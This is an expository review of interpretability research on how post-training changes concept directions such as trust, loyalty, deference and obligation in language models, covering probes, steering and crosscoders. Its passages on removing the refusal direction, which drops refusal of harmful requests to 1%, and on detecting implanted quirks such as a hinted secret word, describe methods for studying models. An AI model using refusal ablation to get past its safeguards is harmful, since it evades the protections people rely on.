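# How post-training changes trust, loyalty, deference and obligation inside language models

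## What could post-training change about a concept?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers turn it into a chat assistant in two steps. They first train it to predict text across a very large body of mostly human writing. The result is a base model, which may well continue a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would. They then train the same network on example conversations, on judgements about which of two replies is better and, more recently, on tasks whose answers a program can check. This second step is called post-training, and it produces a post-trained model, which answers questions.

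Human writing is full of people who trust each other, stand by a group or betray it, defer to experts, and do things because they are obliged to. A network can predict such text more easily if it represents these relationships. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) make this argument for emotions in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They point out that a frustrated customer phrases things differently from a satisfied one, so a network that predicts customers well probably represents frustration. Post-training then teaches the network to act as an assistant, which faces claims it cannot check and instructions from people with different levels of authority. This may change the concepts themselves, or only when and how strongly they affect the model's replies.

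*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) connects the second possibility to the superficial alignment hypothesis (Zhou et al., 2023), the idea that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches format and style. The distinction matters in practice because it is hard to assess an assistant from its answers when its internal state carries a different judgement from the one it gives.

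### From base model to assistant

Commercial developers publish little about how they train their models. The Allen Institute for AI, by contrast, released the training data and checkpoints (the network's weights saved at successive points in training) for its Olmo 3 family, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training. Base training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and then, for the model with 7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens of practice with long documents. The second stage included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. Even the base model had therefore trained on text that resembles an assistant at work, so a deferential habit in it may come partly from that text and not only from novels and forums.

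Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with good replies and trains the network to produce those replies. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts went into a model's training, describes SFT as the same next-token prediction used in pretraining, applied to different text.

Preference optimisation comes next. A person or another model picks the better of two replies to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices, then trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. A last stage, reinforcement learning with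 verifiable rewards, replaces the learned reward with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks whether the answer to a sum is correct.

These stages are small compared with pretraining, which uses trillions of tokens. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) gives the sizes for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model: about 2.2 million SFT examples, 260,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, all on top of an earlier SFT run for the reasoning version of the model. The stages also reward different things. SFT rewards imitation of a given reply, and preference optimisation rewards whatever the judges liked, which may include agreement. Reinforcement learning with a program that checks sums rewards correct answers instead. Comparing checkpoints stage by stage would therefore help explain why an assistant defers, but many developers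 release only the base model and the finished one, and comparing those two cannot show which stage caused the change.

### Concepts as directions

As a model processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model used in many of the comparisons, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so researchers often use the last token's activation to represent the whole text.

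To find a concept in this space, they collect one set of texts that involve it (A) and another set that do not (B), average the activations over each set, and subtract:

v = (mean activation over A) − (mean activation over B)

The vector v is the concept direction. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) computed a loyalty direction this way at every layer, using about 200 short scenarios for each kind of moral concern they studied. They could then score any new text by projecting its activation onto v, which measures how far along v the activation lies. The separation is the distance between the scores of texts with the concept and texts without it. Yu and colleagues divide this distance by the spread of the scores so that they can compare models whose activations differ in overall size.

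Two directions u and v are compared by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.016 above or below zero. A cosine of 0.3 between a base model's direction and its descendant's is therefore far above chance, even though the angle is more than 70 degrees. The comparison makes sense only because the post-trained model starts from the base model's weights and so inherits its coordinates. If the two models had each been trained from scratch, their corresponding coordinates would be unrelated.

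A direction also depends on the texts used to compute it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) averaged static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of context, over stories about emotions. These averages reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts are decodable, even when the writers had been told not to name the emotion, because the stories still contained vocabulary associated with it. A "loyalty" direction may likewise owe much to words such as *team* and *betrayed*. Running the same texts through both versions of a model does not solve this problem, because a cosine near 1 could mean that post-training preserved the concept or only that it preserved how the model represents those words.

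### Trust, loyalty, deference and obligation

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to depend on this even when it can't monitor or control them. This vulnerability distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with bad news. Two employees may cooperate without trusting each other because their manager would punish any cheating. The paper gives the other party's ability, benevolence and integrity as the grounds for trust.

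*TRUSTMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) applies the definition to assistants. The assistant shows trust in the user when its reply relies on a claim from the user that it cannot verify, such as a professional credential or a step already completed. A distrustful reply still fulfils the request without relying on the claim, so distrust in this sense is not refusal. Trust here is the assistant's stance toward the user. A direction computed from stories about two business partners would capture trust as a topic, and it may differ from the direction for the assistant's stance.

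Interpretability researchers take their concept of loyalty from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Loyalty covers what people owe their group, which betrayal violates, and authority covers respect for legitimate rank. The theory groups loyalty, authority and sanctity in a "binding" cluster, separate from care and fairness. If a model's representations follow this grouping, loyalty should lie closer to authority than to care.

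Deference is the weight a claim receives because of its source. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) measured it by attributing a suggested answer to people of increasing rank, for instance from medical student to board-certified physician, and found that higher ranks shifted models' answers more. A wrong diagnosis with a physician's name on it tests deference, while a story about an insolent pupil concerns authority as a moral foundation, which is a different concept. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes deference from capitulation, in which a model drops an answer it has already given because the user objects. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes deference to a cited source from agreement with the user. With the same question and the same wrong answer, interventions on the activations could suppress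 one of the two without equally affecting the other.

Obligation, what someone must do, is the hardest of the four concepts to pin down because researchers mostly approach it through words. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) tested *must*, *ought to*, *should* and *have to*, but left out *may*, which often gives permission. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) point out that even expressions of duty differ in force, in the authority they invoke and in the relationship they presuppose. For example, "you have to" suits a parent, while "patrons must" suits an official notice. They also caution that one form can serve several functions. In "she must be home by now", *must* marks an inference, not a duty. A direction found by contrasting sentences with and without *must* would therefore mix duty with inference.

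### Five things that can change

A researcher who has computed one of these directions in a base model and again in its post-trained version can make five comparisons.

| What may change | What to compare across the two models | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Cosine between the old and the new direction of one concept | Change of concept |
| Separation | Distance along the direction between examples with and without the concept | Either |
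| Angles between concepts | Cosine between, say, trust and loyalty within each model | Change of concept |
| Level of activity | How far the assistant's replies lie along the direction | Change of use |
| Effect on the output | How much the output shifts when the activation moves along the direction | Change of use |

Post-training can largely preserve one concept's direction while changing another's in the same model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base model Llama-3.1-8B with two post-trained descendants, one with SFT only and one with full post-training. The direction separating true from false statements had a high cosine with its counterparts in both descendants, while the direction for refusing harmful requests had a very low cosine with its counterparts. They then added refusal directions to the activations while the models handled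 harmless requests. In the fully post-trained model, its own direction produced refusals every time, but the base model's direction did so in only 8% of cases. In the SFT model, the base model's direction still produced refusals in 85% of cases, despite the low cosine. An old direction can evidently still have some effect after the concept's main direction has changed.

Post-training could change every concept's direction without changing the angles between concepts. If it rotated the whole space, each concept's direction would have a low cosine similarity with its direction before post-training, but loyalty would be exactly as close to authority as before. That would be a much milder change than if loyalty alone moved towards deference. Telling these cases apart requires measuring both how far each direction moved and the angles between concepts.

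If the separation between loyal and disloyal acts shrinks after post-training, the model may distinguish them less well, or it may distinguish them just as well but represent the difference on a smaller scale at that layer, with later layers amplifying it again. Dividing the separation by the spread, as Yu and colleagues do, helps correct for overall scale but does not show whether later layers use the difference.

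Sofroniew and colleagues give an example of a change in activity. They measured the same set of emotion directions in the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, just before the assistant's reply. After post-training, *brooding*, *reflective* and *gloomy* were more active, and *playful* and *enthusiastic* were less active. The researchers say they assumed the directions kept their meaning through post-training and did not test whether the directions had moved. The assumption is plausible because the overall pattern of emotion activity was similar in both versions. But a moved direction can look like a change in activity, as the arithmetic below shows.

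Post-training can change how a concept affects the output. Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on statements containing a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In every model, simple classifiers could recover almost perfectly from the activations whether these statements were true. Several base models nonetheless made poor use of this information in their answers. Post-training corrected this, mainly by changing how the information already present affected the answer.

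### A worked example in two dimensions

In a toy example, activations have only two entries. In the base model, trusting examples average (2, 0) and distrusting examples average (−2, 0), so the trust direction is (4, 0) and the separation is 4. The model acts on a user's claim with probability 1/(1 + e^−s), where the score s is the first entry minus 11/12 of the second. In the base model, the second entry averages zero for both sets of examples, so its weight doesn't affect the comparison. The trusting average has a score of 2, which gives a probability of 88%, and the distrusting average has a score of −2, which gives 12%.

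Two post-training recipes might turn this base into two different assistants, one rotated and one weakened. In the rotated assistant, the trusting average moves to (1.6, 1.2) and the distrusting average to (−1.6, −1.2), while the scoring rule stays the same. The new direction is (3.2, 2.4). Its length is √(3.2² + 2.4²) = 4, so the separation has not changed, and its cosine with the old direction is (4 × 3.2) / (4 × 4) = 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. The trusting average now scores 1.6 − 1.1 = 0.5. In the weakened assistant, both averages stay where they were in the base, but every weight in the scoring rule falls to a quarter of its old value, so the trusting average also scores 2 / 4 = 0.5.

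| Model | Trusting average | Cosine with base direction | Separation | Score, trusting / distrusting | Probability of acting on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 2 / −2 | 88% / 12% |
| Rotated | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 62% / 38% |
| Weakened | (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.5 / −0.5 | 62% / 38% |

The two assistants behave identically on these examples, even though post-training changed the concept in one and only its use in the other. Both act on the claim 62% of the time in the trusting case and 38% of the time in the distrusting case. A test that recorded only the more likely response would not even distinguish them from the base model, because all three models act on the claim more than half the time in the trusting case.

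In the same example, one kind of change can be mistaken for another. Suppose the loyalty direction is (0, 1) in every model. Trust is perpendicular to it in the base model, but in the rotated assistant the cosine between the two is 0.6. A researcher who scored trusting texts for loyalty would now find some, and might conclude that the assistant had gained loyalty when trust had only moved towards it. If she instead read the rotated assistant with the base model's trust direction, as in the emotion study, the trusting average would be 1.6 along that direction, down from 2. She would report that activity had fallen by a fifth when the concept had only turned. Recomputing the trust direction in each model avoids both mistakes here. In real models, this requires probes, steering and other tools, each with its own sources of error.

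Behavioural measures of deference can also mislead because whether a model changes its answer depends partly on how strongly it favoured that answer to begin with. For multiple-choice questions, Yao and colleagues define a model's lead as the log-probability of its own answer minus that of the answer someone is about to suggest, and the push as how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. If a base model has a lead of 1, which makes its own answer about 2.7 times as probable as the alternative, a professor's claim with a push of 1.5 flips the answer. If post-training raises the lead to 3, or about 20 to 1, the same push no longer flips it. Anyone who counted flips would conclude that the model had become less deferential, even though the professor's claim reduced the lead by the same amount as before.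 Yao and colleagues therefore sort the questions into five groups by the size of the lead and compare suggestions only within a group.

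## How can one concept be compared in two versions of a model?

To compare a concept in a base model and its post-trained version, researchers run the same texts, some with the concept and some without, through both models and record the activations at the same layer and token. They can then test whether a probe trained on the base model also detects the concept in the post-trained model, measure the angle between the two models' directions for the concept, or add the base model's direction to the post-trained model's activations and see whether its replies change. Du and colleagues ran all of these tests on Llama-3.1-8B and two models derived from it, and their results show why the tests can disagree about the same concept.

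### Reading one model with another model's probe

A probe takes an activation and returns the probability that the concept is present. The simplest kind projects the activation onto the concept direction and converts the result into a probability. In a transfer test, the researcher trains the probe on the base model, applies it unchanged to the post-trained model, and compares its accuracy with that of a probe trained directly on the post-trained model.

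Du and colleagues did this for true and false statements on six subjects, including cities, inventors and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by picking up the vocabulary of one subject. Each prompt opened with four worked examples, which let the base model answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" without any chat training. When tested on the fully post-trained model, the base model's probe came within four percentage points of that model's own probe on every subject. On cities, the base model's probe was right 96% of the time in the post-trained model but 81% in the base model. Post-training had apparently made true and false statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed.

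A probe can transfer well even if the direction has moved. In the rotated assistant from the two-dimensional example, the base model's probe would still score the trusting average at 1.6 and the distrusting average at −1.6. Unless the examples spread widely around those averages, the old probe would sort them almost perfectly. Accuracy can also fall when the direction has not moved. If post-training adds the same amount to every score, both averages can end up on the same side of the probe's threshold. Accuracy then falls to 50%, although trusting examples still score higher than distrusting ones. Many studies therefore report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen text that involves the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text that does not. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

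Vocabulary can also inflate the scores, as Maruyama and Pace found in an exploratory study of Olmo 3 7B. They computed directions for seven kinds of harmful request, such as violence and privacy violation, at 39 checkpoints from the start of pretraining to the finished assistant. Even at the earliest checkpoints, when the network had learned almost nothing, the directions separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of about 0.9 or higher, because the words in the requests were enough to tell them apart. When a language model rewrote the test requests in different vocabulary, the early scores dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. A transfer test therefore needs a reworded test set.

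Maruyama and Pace also repeated the extraction 20 times with randomly swapped labels. The average AUROC was 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But a single run with random labels is a poor control, because at late checkpoints some runs scored far above or below chance. This happens because a random split can coincide with some real structure in the activations.

### Comparing the directions themselves

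The cosine between directions extracted separately from the two models measures how far the concept's direction has turned, which a transfer test can miss. It should be compared with an upper reference point as well as a chance level. Even within one model, two directions computed from different halves of the same texts will not have a cosine of exactly 1, because each average contains some noise. If the directions from the two halves have a cosine of 0.85 in the base model, a cosine of 0.8 between the base and post-trained models indicates little change.

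The directions should also come from the same layer and token position. For refusal, Du and colleagues tried all layers and token positions and kept the direction that worked best. This is a sensible way to find a strong direction, but if the best layer or position differs between models, a low cosine similarity may be partly due to that difference rather than to training.

### Steering one model with another model's direction

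Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model writes. The researcher either adds the direction to the activations or removes it by subtracting each activation's component along that direction. Du and colleagues did both for refusal, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. They counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry".

| Model steered | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
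|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 17% (unsteered: 21%) | 59% (unsteered: 1%) |
| SFT | SFT | 79% (unsteered: 99%) | 100% (unsteered: 1%) |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Fully post-trained | Fully post-trained | 1% (unsteered: 98%) | 100% (unsteered: 0%) |
| Fully post-trained | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Fully post-trained | Base | 95% | 8% |

Adding a direction tests whether it is enough to produce a behaviour, and removing it tests whether the model depends on it for that behaviour. Adding the base model's direction could trigger refusal in the SFT model, but removing it changed nothing, so the SFT model did not rely on it to refuse. Similarly, a base-model direction that makes an assistant defer when added may not be the one the assistant normally uses to defer.

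The base model's refusal direction worked only moderately well in the base model itself, and removing it barely reduced refusals. If such a direction fails in the post-trained model, post-training may have changed the concept's direction, or the base model may never have had a clear one. A transfer result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction's effect in the model it came from.

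The length of the direction also matters. Du and colleagues added the difference between the two averages at its natural length. If the base model separates harmful from harmless requests less widely, its direction is shorter and pushes less, which could explain part of the fall to 8%. Removal uses only the orientation of the direction, and there the gap between the base model's direction and the post-trained model's own is just as large (95% against 1%). The orientation of the refusal direction therefore does seem to have changed.

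To make pushes comparable, researchers scale them to the activation they change:

h′ = h + a ‖h‖ w

Here h is the activation at the current token, ‖h‖ is its length, w is the concept direction with its length set to 1, and a is the strength. With a = 0.1, the push is always a tenth as long as the activation. Without this scaling, a vector of length 5 would be half as long as an activation of length 10 but only an eighth as long as one of length 40. Later layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so the vector's effect depends on its length relative to the activation's. The same vector would therefore seem weaker in the model with longer activations, even if the concept worked identically in both. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google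 model, has longer activations than the base version.

Even after scaling by length, a push of the same relative length disturbs some models more than others. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used the scaled formula but set the strength ten times lower for Gemma-3-12B than for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B. They compared directions at a fixed side effect, so that a direction could not score better merely by disrupting the model more. They measured this side effect as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities after unrelated sentences from Wikipedia.

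### The best probe is not the best steering direction

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best produces it, although researchers often train a probe and then steer with it. Suppose that trusting texts raise both entries of a two-number activation by 1 on average, but that the second entry also varies for unrelated reasons, with nine times the variance of the first. The difference between the averages is (1, 1). The best probe divides each entry of that difference by its variance, because the noisier entry is less reliable for detecting trust. The probe therefore points along (1, 1/9), about 39 degrees away from the difference between the averages. If later layers use both entries, steering along the probe leaves out most of the concept's effect on the second.

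Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole family of directions between these extremes:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average activations for the two labels, Σ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction close to the best probe, and a very large λ gives Δμ itself. In the three post-trained models named above, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. In every model, the directions that steered best were closer to Δμ than the best probe was. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of Δμ's steering effect at the same level of side effects. For sentiment, it steered about as well as Δμ, but directions closer to Δμ steered better than either. The best probe and the best steering direction differed in 59 of 60 combinations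 of model, concept and layer.

They also transferred directions from one model to another. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A transferred Δμ kept between 44% and 93% of the steering effect, and in 11 of 12 cases it kept a smaller share than the probe did. These models come from different companies, so they are much less alike than a base model and its descendant, but the result is still a reason to expect probes to survive post-training better than steering directions do. Two studies could therefore both be right if one found that a base model's trust probe still works in the assistant and the other found that the base model's steering direction no longer does.

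### One dictionary for two models

All the tests so far require the researcher to choose a concept in advance. Sparse autoencoders do not. They are small networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, with only a few in use at any token:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each entry i in the dictionary is a feature. It has a decoder vector dᵢ, which is a direction in activation space, and an activity fᵢ, which is zero for most texts. The constant vector b is the same for every text. Training minimises

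‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

so the autoencoder has to reproduce the activation x closely while keeping the total activity low. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "refusal" or "baking".

A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, extends this to two models. It encodes the activations of both into one set of activities fᵢ, but it learns two decoder vectors for each feature, one to rebuild the base model's activation and one to rebuild the post-trained model's. The loss adds up the errors and the penalties for both. If a feature is useful only in the post-trained model, its base-model vector should shrink towards zero, which suggests a simple test:

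Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_post‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_post‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A value near 1 marks a feature as chat-only, a value near 0 as base-only, and a value near 0.5 as shared. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced these three clusters on Gemma 2 2B.

A shared feature has one decoder vector in each model, and the cosine between the two vectors can also reveal change. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a small Claude base model with a version fine-tuned to be helpful. Most shared features had a cosine near 1, but others were lower, some below zero. They interpret a low cosine as the two models using the same feature differently. In this report, a change in the vector counts as a change of concept, even if the feature responds to the same texts.

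### Why many "chat-only" features were false

Minder and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most were also present in the base model. The team traced the error to the crosscoder's penalty on feature activity, which can make shared features look exclusive to the chat model.

One of these is called complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature with activity 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the post-trained model's activation but only 0.2 to the base model's, and let λ be 0.5. For a contribution of length c, training the crosscoder sets the decoder length s to minimise (c − s)² + 0.5s. The best length is 0.75 for the post-trained model and 0 for the base model, where the penalty outweighs any gain in accuracy. Δ is then exactly 1, so the feature looks as if post-training created it,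 although the base model has it at a fifth of the strength.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active on the same texts. The penalty cannot prevent this because it equals f‖d_base‖ + f‖d_post‖ whether the two vectors belong to one feature or two. Minder and colleagues found such pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity of 1.

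To detect both errors, they calculated the scaling of each chat-only feature that would best help rebuild the base model's activations, and divided it by the scaling that worked best for the post-trained model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature really is specific to the post-trained model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Doing this calculation on the crosscoder's errors detects shrinkage, and doing it on the crosscoder's reconstructions detects decoupling.

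Their remedy replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on how many features can be active. A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts, here an average of 100 per token, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, short decoder vectors are no longer pushed all the way to zero, and splitting a concept across two features takes up two places within the limit when one would be enough. Most chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the test.

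The surviving features also affected the output. Minder and colleagues added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the post-trained model, and measured how much closer the output came to the post-trained model's own. Of 3,176 features ranked by Δ, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a reply, and the bottom half closed only 6%. But over whole replies, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as all the features in its dictionary. A concept's absence from the dictionary is therefore weak evidence that post-training did not change it.

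### Are any of the features social?

The chat-specific features that remained in Gemma 2 2B mostly concern the work of an assistant. Several respond to different grounds for refusal, such as dangerous instructions or stereotypes about a nationality. Others respond to jokes, requests for a rewrite, the desired length of a reply, and questions about the model's own feelings. The feature closest to trust is active when the user states something false, since an assistant has to notice a doubtful claim before it can decline to rely on it. But noticing that a statement is false is different from distrusting the person who made it, and a test to separate the two would have to keep the false statement and change the speaker. The features that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found in the helpful Claude model concern chatbot behaviour and tool use.

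Crosscoders are also biased against finding small changes. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models at once, so shared features tend to fill a dictionary with limited room. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that model-specific features are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many mix unrelated topics. They then reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for material common to both models and gave these a much lower penalty. The remaining model-specific features became easier to interpret.

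Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *Delta-Crosscoder* by reserving 80% of the dictionary for differences and adding a loss term that trains these features to predict the gap between the two models' activations. They tested the method on ten models, each narrowly fine-tuned to have a known quirk, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of giving risky financial advice. Delta-Crosscoder found a feature that controlled the quirk in all ten models, while the method with reserved shared features found one in six and a BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 found one in four. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, every reserved feature stayed close to the value that indicates equal presence in both, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

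The features from these tests include a toxic persona, refusal, and a secret word that the model had learned to hint at. In several cases, steering the original model along the feature produced the same behavior, so narrow fine-tuning had apparently led the model to use an ability it already had. But many of the starting models were already assistants, so the results do not show what happens when a base model becomes one.

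Dedicated-feature crosscoders divide the dictionary before training, so that each model gets features that cannot contribute to the other's reconstruction. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used them to compare assistants from different companies. They found a feature in Qwen3-8B that moves answers towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for American exceptionalism, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. They also computed a direction for sycophancy separately in Llama and used the shared features to translate it into Qwen, where it produced similar flattery.

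The two national features come closest to loyalty, meaning siding with a group, and the sycophancy direction concerns how the assistant treats the user. Neither result shows what post-training did, because both compare one finished assistant with another. Jiralerspong and Bricken also point out that a feature exclusive to one model shows only that the representation is exclusive. Llama may well have the concept of alignment with the Chinese Communist Party without a matching direction. When they tried the method on a base model and its fine-tuned version, it handled near-duplicate features in the two models poorly.

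None of these studies reports a chat-specific feature for trust, loyalty, deference or obligation as defined above. Minder and colleagues studied one layer of a small model, and they note that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations. If post-training mostly changes when an assistant uses its existing concept of trust, a list of chat-only features is unlikely to show that change. Researchers studying these four concepts still have to extract each one deliberately and compare it across the two models.

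### When the chat template causes the difference

Assistants usually receive text inside a chat template, a fixed format whose special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A base model has had little or no training on these markers. If only the post-trained model gets the template, the two models differ in their input as well as their training. The last token, where many studies measure, is then a marker in one model and ordinary text in the other.

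In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only features were mainly active on template markers. In another experiment, they gave the later layers of the post-trained model its own activations at the markers and the base model's activations everywhere else. The output came at least as close to the post-trained model's normal output as it did when they added the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of the assistant's behaviour apparently depends on what the model computes at these few tokens.

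The simplest remedy is to give both models the same plain text, as Sadeghi and Becker did with their three assistants. This should be enough for studying loyalty as a topic in a story, but it may not be enough for studying the assistant's own trust in a user, since the model may not act as an assistant without the template. A better design is to test both models with and without the template. If the trust direction differs between the base and post-trained models even in plain text, the template cannot be the cause. If the change appears only when the post-trained model receives the template, post-training has tied the concept to the assistant's role.

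### When the axis comes from the wrong model

The rotated assistant showed why a researcher should extract the direction in both models. She can then test each direction in both models, which gives four results instead of the one from a one-way transfer test.

Maruyama and Pace's checkpoints show that comparing models along a single axis can be misleading. Harmfulness directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 of pretraining worked well throughout pretraining but much less well in the post-trained checkpoints. A researcher who had only these directions might conclude that post-training had damaged the model's representation of harm. But directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked in both stages, and the post-trained model's directions worked in checkpoints back to about the same step. The finished assistant's harmfulness direction was therefore already readable by the middle of pretraining.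 These tests used the original vocabulary, so shared words may account for some of the agreement.

Steering again gave weaker evidence that the versions share a concept. Directions from late pretraining changed the finished assistant's refusal rate only modestly, while directions from any post-training checkpoint changed it strongly. Directions from very early in training were so long that steering with them made the model write nonsense, and even when scaled to the activation's length, they did not control refusal reliably.

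### When everything moves at once

If post-training changes the whole activation space, every concept direction will move, including the one under study. Maruyama and Pace compared each harmfulness direction across all the checkpoints. Cosine similarities were high within each of three periods (early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training) but lower between them. The change from the base model to the SFT model was pronounced. The pattern was nearly the same for all seven kinds of harm, and the average activation for harmless requests changed along with them. Maruyama and Pace conclude that most of the movement came from a change in the whole activation space.

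The study's design probably exaggerates the agreement. Each of the seven directions is the average for one kind of harm minus the same harmless average, so any change in the harmless average moves all seven together. During SFT, however, the directions for privacy violations and hate speech moved somewhat closer to the general direction for harm. This is better evidence of a concept-specific change than any of the cosines between checkpoints, because rotating the whole space could change those cosines but not the angles between directions within a checkpoint.

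Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the shape of the whole space without choosing any concept. They calculated how much of the variation in the final layer's activations lies along each of its main axes, and from these shares pᵢ the effective rank:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If two axes each carry half of the variation, the effective rank is 2. If one carries 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. In Tülu 3.1, an openly documented assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank rose during SFT and DPO and fell during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Rotating the space or stretching it evenly would not change the effective rank, so post-training must have done more than rotate or evenly stretch the space. Because the stages changed the effective rank in opposite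 directions, comparing only the base model and the finished assistant would show just the net effect. The study does not link these changes to particular concepts, but they could alter the separation and cosine of every concept at once.

A claim that post-training changed one concept in particular therefore needs control concepts. If the trust direction has a cosine of 0.6 with its counterpart in the base model, and ten unrelated concepts average 0.62, trust has changed about as much as the others. Du and colleagues' study includes such a control. The truth direction stayed the same in the models where the refusal direction changed, so a shift of the whole space probably doesn't explain the change in refusal.

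A more direct remedy is to estimate the global shift and remove it. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on thousands of neutral texts, with no information about truthfulness or sentiment. One could fit a similar map from a base model to its post-trained descendant, apply it to the base model's trust direction, and compare the result with the descendant's trust direction. If the map is accurate, any remaining difference would be specific to trust. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variation on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about the concepts, so a poor fit could easily be mistaken for a change in the concept. A base model and its descendant should be easier to match. Maruyama and Pace leave open whether a single such map would account for most of the movement they saw.

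## Do base models already represent loyalty, authority and obligation?

Most of the evidence on loyalty and authority comes from Yu and colleagues, who compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. The models were Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion), Qwen3-30B and Mistral-7B. All seven base models seem to represent both concepts, although loyalty only faintly. The evidence on obligation is much more limited, consisting of a small probing experiment on legal cases and two studies of how assistants use and interpret words such as *must*.

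### Directions from scenarios, tested on Reddit posts

Psychologists wrote the original scenarios to study moral judgement in people. Each is a single sentence about someone breaching one of the five foundations. In one care scenario, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write more in the same style until they had over 200 for each foundation, and human experts checked the additions. The team also collected 216 scenarios in which someone breaks a social convention without doing anything immoral.

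The loyalty direction at each layer contrasts the loyalty scenarios with these breaches of convention. Both sets describe someone breaking a norm, in sentences of the same form, so subtracting one from the other should remove the general idea of breaking a norm and leave what is specific to loyalty.

The researchers then tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled for moral content. They kept only posts with a single, confident label, and used none of them to compute the directions. This is harder than sorting more scenarios of the same kind, because the posts vary in style and length, so a direction that had only picked up the format of the scenarios would fail.

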